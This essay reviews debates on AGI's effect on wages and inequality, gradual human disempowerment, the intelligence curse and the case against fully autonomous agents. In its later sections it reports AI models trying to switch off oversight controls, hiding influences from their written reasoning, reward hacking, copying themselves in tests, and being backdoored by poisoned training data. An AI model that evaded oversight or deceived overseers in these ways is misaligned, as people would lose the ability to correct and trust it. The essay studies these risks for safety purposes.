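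In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing so smoothly. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, and the specialised chips used for AI face the same physical limits. AI may also cost too much to use even where it can already do a job. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could take over, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slower chip progress and high costs could delay the collapse of the labour share by a long time, but this evidence does not show that they would prevent it.

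Restrepo's title refers to what this would mean for workers. The economy would collapse if half of them stopped work today, but hardly anyone would notice if they did so in a world where human labour earned 0.08% of income.

### Higher than when?

Restrepo's reassuring result compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that the economy is already partly automated, and that workers may not gain from moving from there to full automation. A small invented economy that follows Restrepo's rules shows how much the starting point matters. It has 100 workers, who can either design or build, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of design and building. AI needs one unit of compute to do a unit of design and four to do a unit of building.

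| Stage | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI can design but not build; 10,000 units of compute | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| AI can do both; 10,000 units of compute | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |

With AGI, the workers earn twice what they earned before AI existed, which is consistent with Restrepo's theorem. But that is 80% less than they earned when AI could do only half the work. Builders could charge more while AI could not build, because their labour was scarce, and they lost that premium when AI learned to build.

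How wages change along the way also depends on what limits automation. If AI could do both jobs from the start and compute arrived slowly, the wage would climb from 0.5 to 1 and stay there. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition and expects it to be gradual. If automation is instead limited by what AI is able to do, he expects sudden losses for some workers and temporary windfalls for those whose skills AI cannot yet copy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like this second case, since AI's abilities have been arriving in leaps. If so, people who now earn well because they work with AI have less reason to expect AGI to raise their pay than Restrepo's theorem suggests.

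### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Restrepo's theorem also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs something else in limited supply, because workers in a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. For example, a farmer could not go back to the old methods if a data centre had outbid him for the field.

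Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from this problem. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labour, since software workers can multiply as fast as factories can make hardware for them. A simple production function with a fixed amount of land shows the effect:

Output = A × labour^0.8 × land^0.2

In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker would add to output, which is proportional to A × (land / labour)^0.2, where A is the level of technology. If labour supply rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 1000^−0.2 of its old level, or about a quarter. It falls by just as much if equipment grows in step with labour and the exponents on the two add up to 0.8. A would have to quadruple to offset the fall, which over 20 years means growth of about 7% a year.

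The result depends heavily on how much land matters. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same thousandfold rise would cut the wage by only about 30%. But this kind of function holds land's share of income constant. If nothing could easily replace land, that share would rise as land became scarcer, and wages would fall further.

Barnett thinks the fall in wages could come within a few years or be delayed for a long time. AI workers might multiply faster than railways and factories, which are harder to copy than software, but AI could also speed up invention enough to keep wages rising. Invention has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, but for millennia before that, population growth kept pushing wages back to subsistence. He expects the older pattern to return because invention has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply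 output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the past, starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence, because when pay fell too low to live on, the number of workers shrank until pay rose again. AGI would remove that limit, because AI workers could keep competing at any wage that covered their energy costs. If they did more work per unit of energy than a human body does, people could no longer earn enough to eat. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, but his essay gives no calculation for these figures. He is still broadly optimistic about people's welfare, since they could live on investments, state support or charity.

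Restrepo thinks AGI would do less harm than this, partly because it would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even without that expansion, people's combined income from wages and land would rise. The production function above gives the same result. If wages start at 80 and rents at 20, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts people's total wages to 20 and raises rents to about 5,000. Their combined income rises about 50-fold, but anyone who rents a home and lives on a wage is ruined.

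### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people would always have something useful to do, even if AI were better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, first published in 2024). A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals. Similarly, suppose a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human gets the job.

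The example shows that the doctor would have work, but not how much she would earn. If a fifth of that compute could give a patient the same $200 of care, using it would mean losing $400 of engineering, so the doctor would be cheaper. Suppose compute then became so plentiful that the full amount added only $500 wherever anyone used it. The care would now cost $100 in compute, and the doctor could charge no more than that, even though she would keep her comparative advantage. Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to cover food.

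Smith answers that compute would not lose its value in this way. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of everything AI can do, so the price of using AI for minor tasks keeps rising. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of compute settles at a constant level, and wages settle with it. His extended model, in which AI also does science, gives Smith some support. Growing knowledge makes each unit of compute more productive, and the output equation implies that wages rise too, even as the labour share vanishes.

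Restrepo also explains why Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would keep some essential kind of work to themselves. If AI did half of the essential jobs and people did the other half, the AI half could keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size and held back the whole economy. It would then be worth moving some compute into the human half. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs then set the price the small country can get.

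In some jobs, hiring a person may also cost more than the wage. Patel suggested to Trammell and Imas that it would be hard to fit a person into production lines built for AI, where machines would exchange information thousands of times faster than people think. Trammell agreed, and said that a person doing the last tenth of a job could lower the speed or quality of the rest.

Smith's position is more cautious than his headline. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Compute might be such a limit, because human brains do not run on chips, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but lost out anyway because people found better uses for the land and effort that horses took up.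 Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Like Barnett, he thinks the danger lies in AI bidding up the price of things people cannot live without.

### Work that people want people to do

Customers might also insist that humans do some kinds of work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see humans struggle, so no amount of compute could replace the athletes. If such work made up a large part of what people wanted, Restrepo's cap on wages would no longer hold.

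In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that human labour could keep its value. He says that nearly 50 million people in the United States already work in what he calls the "relational sector", where the value of the work depends partly on a person doing it, as in teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. If machines made other goods cheap, people would have more to spend on this kind of work, and richer households already devote more of their budgets to it. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21% more. This is good evidence that people care who made a picture, but weaker evidence on whether they would pay extra for a human to fill in their insurance forms or treat their pneumonia.

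Trammell has worked out how strong this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people who get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, however many they have, and at most 1 unit from human services:

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. If L stays at 1, the labour share rises from about 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People care far more about the machine-made goods, but they eventually have so many that another one is worth almost nothing, while human services stay scarce.

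Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines would keep inventing new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their extra wealth on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of it, because people buy new goods such as cars and smartphones instead. Human services also take up time that customers could spend on something better, and someone who prefers a driverless taxi might not take one with a driver even for free. If customers would refuse enough human services even for free, Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero without any shortage of land.

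Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. If AI did everything in a doctor's job except deliver the diagnosis, and patients paid more to hear it from a person, the doctor would still have a job. He accepts that the labour share may shrink and argues only that it would remain substantial, which is a weaker claim than the one Trammell rejects. He cites what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers that billionaires can buy only what already exists, so their habits are weak evidence of how people would spend if they could also buy whatever AI had invented. Trammell's argument is stronger for the long run. Imas may well be right about the next few decades, but he told Patel that economists lack the data to know. They would have to ask customers, job by job, how much more they would pay to keep a person involved.

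### What decides the wage, and who gets the rest

Wages could stay high even if AI matched or surpassed people at everything. This could happen if AI expanded the supply of energy, materials and usable land, or improved technology, fast enough to offset the large increase in labour, or if people still wanted work done by other people. Wages would fall below subsistence only if AI could replace nearly all human labour and also pushed up the price of some necessity, such as food or land, faster than technology could lower it. Even in the favourable case, workers could lose much of what they now earn because their labour is scarce.

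In all these cases, most of the income no longer paid as wages goes to the owners of the machines and the land. In the invented economy of designers and builders, full automation produces 2,600 units of output, and the 100 workers earn 100 of them. If outsiders own the compute, each worker gets 1, compared with 5 when AI could only design. If the workers own it equally, each gets 26, compared with 10 before. The technology and the wage are the same in both cases, so whether full automation ruins the workers or makes them richer than ever depends only on who owns the compute.

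Ownership is now very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The main asset of many poorer households is a house, which is of little use for building or running AI. They suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

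Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Imas told Patel that he would worry about people who lived on a government cheque, because they would depend on whoever was in power. A stake in companies would give everyone property rights, but someone would have to choose the companies and could choose wrongly. The stake would also take years to pay out, too late to help a person who lost a job six months after the scheme began.

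## The argument that civilisation would stop serving people without any revolt

Imas's worry about people who live on a government cheque also applies to companies and cultures, since any institution that no longer needs people has less reason to treat them well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end human influence over the world even if no machine ever seized power and each AI system did what its owner asked. They make six claims:

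1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three run on human work and thought.
3. If they come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where they already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
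5. Harmful change in one makes harmful change in the others more likely.
6. If all three drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. This idea is hard to test because every society so far has needed its people.

### Economy, culture and state

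Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Shoppers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and shoppers have money mainly because they are paid to work. People can also push back deliberately by striking or refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. But a strike achieves little if the employer can carry on without the strikers, and AI would give a harmful industry all the staff it wanted. As the share of income going to workers fell, people would lose influence as customers too. Companies would still have strong reasons to automate, because a firm that waited for human approval of each decision would be slower than its rivals.

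People could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that they will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can write, recommend and pass on ideas itself, so a harmful ideology might outlast its human followers, and it could spread before people learned to recognise it. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users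 and journalists published their conversations with it, the text ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that machines can help keep a cultural pattern alive.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Wanting skilled workers and willing soldiers gives them a reason to offer schools and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may have done more than elections to keep states responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could watch the population and operate weapons without refusing orders. It could also draft and interpret laws until nobody could follow them without AI's help.

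These parts of society can correct each other, as when a government regulates an industry, but they can also harm each other through the same connections. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one part can also move it to another. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read, and if voters gain more power over the government, so does whoever shapes their opinions. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites the political effects of social media, but these do not establish that culture must change first. A company that replaces its staff and then lobbies against regulation would start the same process from the economy.

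### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people remain comfortable but lose their share of influence. If people's combined income doubled from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grew from 100 to 10,000, everyone could be better off, yet people would direct only 2% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

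In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms in a world that looks rich. This can happen when people control only a small share of spending. With 2%, for example, they may be unable to outbid AI companies for land and energy.

Neither condition is defined as permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that people can be dependent without losing their influence. A country can depend completely on electricity and still change how it runs its power stations.

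Opinions differ widely on how likely the permanent kind is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks unprecedented abundance and freedom are also possible.

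### A state that lives on AI firms

An invented example shows how the process might work in government. A country taxes all income at 30%. At first workers earn 800 and AI firms earn 200, so the government collects 300, four fifths of it from workers. Years later workers still earn 800, but AI firms earn 7,200. The government now collects 2,400, only a tenth of it from workers.

Suppose a training scheme that costs 10 raises workers' output by 40 and brings in 12 in tax, so it pays for itself. Once AI can do most of what the scheme teaches, it adds only 4 to output and brings in 1.2 in tax. Spending the 10 on a power station for data centres might still return 12. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would close the scheme and build the power station.

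Workers would also lose bargaining power to the AI firms. A general strike, which once threatened 80% of the government's revenue, would now threaten 10%, while the firms could put 90% at risk by threatening to move abroad. The government could afford to replace lost wages with a monthly payment, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income when it relied little on their taxes. If they protested, AI surveillance could help the police break up the movement early.

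However, the government in this example is eight times richer than before. It can easily afford the training scheme, but it has no financial reason to pay for it. Governments already spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never repay the money through tax on their work, partly because retired people vote and have families who care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's pensioners live in societies that still need workers and soldiers, so we cannot infer from their treatment how a state that needed neither would behave.

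*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI models process, and should do so before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would make the state more reliant on AI. It would protect citizens only if something other than the government's goodwill secured their claim to the money.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

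This problem is best known as the "intelligence curse", after Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The term means that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once general AI does the work. Drago and Laine base the idea on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who sells oil needs a port and some engineers but has little financial reason to educate everyone else. The Democratic Republic of Congo has mineral deposits worth a reported $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

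Not all oil states fit this pattern. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, resources provide about 30% of state revenue in Norway and about a third in Congo. Yet Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

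Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. This is encouraging for rich democracies, which could set up strong institutions before AI provides much of their revenue. According to research the essay cites, Oman's rulers spent on welfare because they feared revolt.

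But Norway still needs its people. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than petroleum, and people run its ministries and army. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers, and to make a revolt like the one Oman's rulers feared much easier to prevent. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would keep improving. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall, but it doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens.

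A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different objection, that AI able to run the whole economy would already be capable enough to escape control, so job losses are the wrong thing to worry about. This may be right about complete automation, but citizens' bargaining power would begin to shrink long before then, as it did in the invented country, where people were still working.

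### Competition among AI systems

Some writers expect competition to change AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks argues that evolution needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three, because companies build many different systems, adapt old ones to make new ones, and copy those that succeed. He expects the winners to be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

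Suppose a tenth of AI agents follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" and the rest follow the rule "never break the law". The first kind have more options and sometimes earn their owners more. If this makes them multiply 10% faster in each round of copying, they become a majority after 24 rounds and 93% of all agents after 50. But if customers and courts punish their owners, so that they multiply 10% more slowly, they fall below 0.1% after 50 rounds. Selection magnifies a small advantage whichever kind of agent has it, so Hendrycks also has to show that harmful traits would have the advantage. He argues that firms and countries under pressure will choose performance over safety, and that those that don't will fall behind.

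In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and can select for obedience. Engineers also redesign systems deliberately and borrow ideas from rivals, while wild evolution works mostly through small, unplanned changes passed from parent to offspring. So even ruthless competition between companies differs from blind selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

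The dispute continued in the journal PNAS, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because breeders judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing the fault, but a million people using the system would probably encounter it. They add that AI systems in tests have already copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to.

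In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without knowing any genetics, and that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone. But a badly bred dog cannot do damage on the scale that worries Müller and colleagues, which weakens the comparison. Both sides still want to keep self-replicating agents from operating outside controlled settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable tests of when a system has become able to evolve, which regulators would need to enforce such a ban.

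Domesticating AI would not prevent gradual disempowerment. An obedient AI that replaces a company's staff on the owner's orders weakens those workers as much as a selfish one would. Boudry and Friederich's argument is a reason to think a population of power-hungry machines is less likely, but it does not show that people would keep their bargaining power.

### Does general intelligence endanger its own species?

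In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence is dangerous by its nature, because the ability to change the world develops faster than the ability to predict the results. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. On this view, even well-aligned AGI would add to the danger. Klotz also cites a study which found that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly.

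The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak evidence. It compares a group of related genera with a single species, and it picks a group that happened to survive while countless other unintelligent ones died out. Klotz admits the survivorship bias. His evidence from mass extinctions is no stronger, since no animal alive at the time could have understood or deflected an asteroid. Slow breeding is a problem for large-brained mammals, but not for software.

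Klotz says the most compelling objection to his case is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies that people have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to control them. This is a reasonable argument for caution about AI, but it relies on roughly a century of one species' history, and the fossil record adds almost no support.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In both scenarios, he argues, feedback only makes matters worse. Companies use their wealth to win favourable laws, which make them wealthier,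 but layoffs never cause a backlash strong enough to stop them.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank by causing a panic. Likewise, layoffs could turn the public against AI even if the real cause was bad management. Such beliefs can lead to organised action, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and people it has displaced.

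Institutions would also lead countries to develop differently. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain settled its dispute over railway track width by law in 1846, and choices about open models or training data may be just as hard to reverse. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

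Personal relationships with AI could increase or reduce support for it. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People with such attachments might defend AI. Others might resist it because they feel it limits their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Together these mechanisms lead to what he calls a "social singularity", an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, when AI transforms everything. If enough people believe superintelligence is coming, they may restrict or stop it before it arrives, making their prediction false.

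Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest broke out. He does not say how likely each path is or exactly when a given mechanism would prevail. His critique is strong against the idea of a smooth decline that nobody opposes, but weaker against the idea that people could still lose in the end.

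Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance. They expect pressure on one part of society to undermine people's efforts to protect another, and they think an AI-equipped state could stop unrest before it mattered. They also answer Jedlička's point about different countries. If cautious countries give up economic and military power, the strongest states may be those whose people have the least influence.

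The timing of a backlash therefore matters, because workers can threaten to strike and soldiers can refuse orders only while someone needs them. An early backlash could change the outcome, but the same backlash 20 years later might fail. Evidence that protest had slowed automation in an industry where AI was already cheaper than people would support Jedlička's view. If governments kept passing limits and companies kept finding ways around them, that would support the view of Kulveit and colleagues.

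### Votes, property and honest advisers

People might also keep control through rights they already have. Elections would continue in the gradual scenario, and voters could insist on schools and pensions even if these brought the state no revenue. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while voters formed their opinions from AI-made news, so elections would decide less. This is a plausible danger, though Norway's experience suggests that a well-informed electorate can control much wealth it did not work for.

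Property offers a less certain defence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine instead expects AI to make those already in power more effective and harder to displace. Neither outcome would help someone who owns only a house. Property rights also depend on courts and police, which people might not be able to count on once they had lost their influence over the state. Still, many aristocrats stayed comfortable long after they stopped ruling, so property may protect people better from absolute disempowerment than from relative disempowerment.

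The last objection is that aligned AI could warn people. If everyone had a loyal and highly capable adviser, someone would notice the danger and explain how to avoid it. However, better private advice does not solve a problem that arises from each party following its own interest. If the head of a company asks such an adviser whether to keep human managers, it may truthfully answer that keeping them would hurt the company because its rivals will not keep theirs, even though everyone would be better off if all the companies did.

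AI could help more by negotiating and enforcing agreements between rivals. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively, but they expect these measures mostly to delay the process, because the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

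## The argument for building tools and not self-directed minds

Some researchers propose never building machines that can do without people, which is a blunter approach than taxing AI or giving people AI delegates. Companies could still make AI as knowledgeable as they liked, but a person would have to keep some control over what it did. Supporters think the danger comes more from self-direction than from intelligence.

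### How control passes to the machine

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents on five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model decides. An invented example of software that handles a shop's complaints shows how the levels differ.

| Level | What the model does with a complaint | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
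| Simple processor | Summarises it | Everything the program does next |
| Router | Sends it to refunds or to repairs | How each department's software works |
| Tool call | Fills in the refund form, including the amount | Which task the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Checks the order, writes to the courier, pays the refund and decides when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Finds no tool for recalling a parcel, so writes one and runs it | Nothing |

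The step from a multi-step agent to one that writes and runs its own code matters most for security. If the developers never gave a multi-step agent a way to contact strangers, it cannot send them a customer list, but an agent that writes and runs its own code could create the missing tool.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that risks to safety, security and privacy grow at every step up the scale. Helpfulness and efficiency can also improve, but mistakes can spread further. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and nobody checks them, a 100-step job has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles.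 Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people averted war by checking the warning against other systems.

Mitchell and colleagues based this judgement about risk on reasoning, not on a count of accidents at each level. The reasoning is persuasive, but their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is harder to defend now. Claude wrote and ran new code when it translated Sumner's 535,000 lines, and that ability defines the top level. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they object only to agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", and that a coding agent confined to a copy of one project is acceptable. Safety would then depend on the constraints holding, and they did not hold for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her co-authors work.

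### What is left for the user to do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents by the user's role. Its example is an agent researching the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level. An *operator* plans the work, and the agent suggests searches. A *collaborator* divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A *consultant* gives advice and can pause the agent, but cannot do its work herself. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs a password or permission for an important step. An *observer* can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch.

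Since the model is the same in all five cases, the essay concludes that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that even a very capable agent can be required to ask before acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, uses this scale and includes only systems that work at least as collaborators.

Mitchell's scale describes what a system could do, and the Knight scale describes how closely anyone supervises it, so the same system can rank very differently on each. A coding agent that waits for permission before running each program it writes is at the top of Mitchell's scale, but its user is still an approver on the Knight scale. A simple program that sorts complaints all night with nobody watching is near the bottom of Mitchell's scale, but its user is only an observer. A sensible rule would have to consider both capability and supervision.

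The Knight essay does not propose banning the observer level, and accepts that full autonomy might be justified in a sealed environment or where the material is so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse. It proposes that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, then repeat the process whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. The approver's role is the weak point in such a scheme, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them. The essay warns that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this.

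### Twelve arguments of uneven strength

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of system: those that pursue objectives people set, those that also adapt to a changing environment, and those that develop their own objectives. It gives 12 arguments against building systems that set their own objectives without "responsible human oversight".

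The strongest arguments concern what a system may hide. Models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning things that influenced the answer, so reading that reasoning is not a reliable check. In one experiment, models that researchers had pushed hard towards a goal tried to switch off the controls meant for overseeing them. An attacker who slips fewer than 50 doctored examples into the training data can make a network misbehave in chosen cases and perform normally in all others. These are all good reasons for an outside check that does not rely on what the system reports about itself.

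Several of the other arguments apply equally to tools. Hiring software can discriminate, and accounting software can put a bookkeeper out of work, without setting their own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues also point out that the number of AI incidents in the news rose from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023. But their figures end in January 2024, before companies sold many agents, and the number of people using AI was growing quickly, so the rise provides almost no evidence about autonomy. Their evidence that people trust AI blindly also counts against their own remedy, because people who accept a machine's output without question make poor overseers.

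Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that people slow down progress that autonomous AI could speed up. They reply that removing people would leave them feeling useless, which is true but would not persuade a patient waiting for a cure. Their reply to the proposal to make AI friendly from the start is stronger. They note that developers already try to do this, and that the training they use has produced flattery and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded. They give a similar answer about company safeguards. Anthropic reported that training a model on written principles cut harmful outputs by 95%, but this does not guarantee safety. Human oversight doesn't guarantee it either, and Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to decide what that oversight should consist of.

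Another counterargument draws on Kant's view that a truly autonomous being acts morally. Adewumi and colleagues answer that people are autonomous and still wage wars. A Kantian would reply that people who act wrongly are not fully autonomous in Kant's sense. This is not reassuring, because nobody would know whether a machine was autonomous in that sense until it had behaved well for a long time.

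Some philosophers think a rational machine would never change its final goal, while Adewumi and colleagues think the ability to reconsider goals is a mark of intelligence. The case for danger does not depend on which view is right. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory ruins its owner by pursuing exactly the goal he gave it. Adewumi and colleagues also say that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity without setting their own objectives, so a ban limited to machines that choose their own goals would not cover this threat.

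### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would weigh all the plausible theories together to calculate the probability of an answer.

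Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to explain, whereas today's language models learn by imitating it. Suppose thousands of people post that a supplement cures colds. Scientist AI would record that they said so and compare the possible reasons. Say it starts with a 10% chance that the supplement works. The probability of seeing this many posts is 90% if the supplement works and 60% if it does not, because the seller would pay for praise anyway. The posts would raise the chance that it works to only about 14%. If the supplement also passed a trial that 80% of effective treatments pass and 5% of useless ones do, the chance would rise to about 73%.

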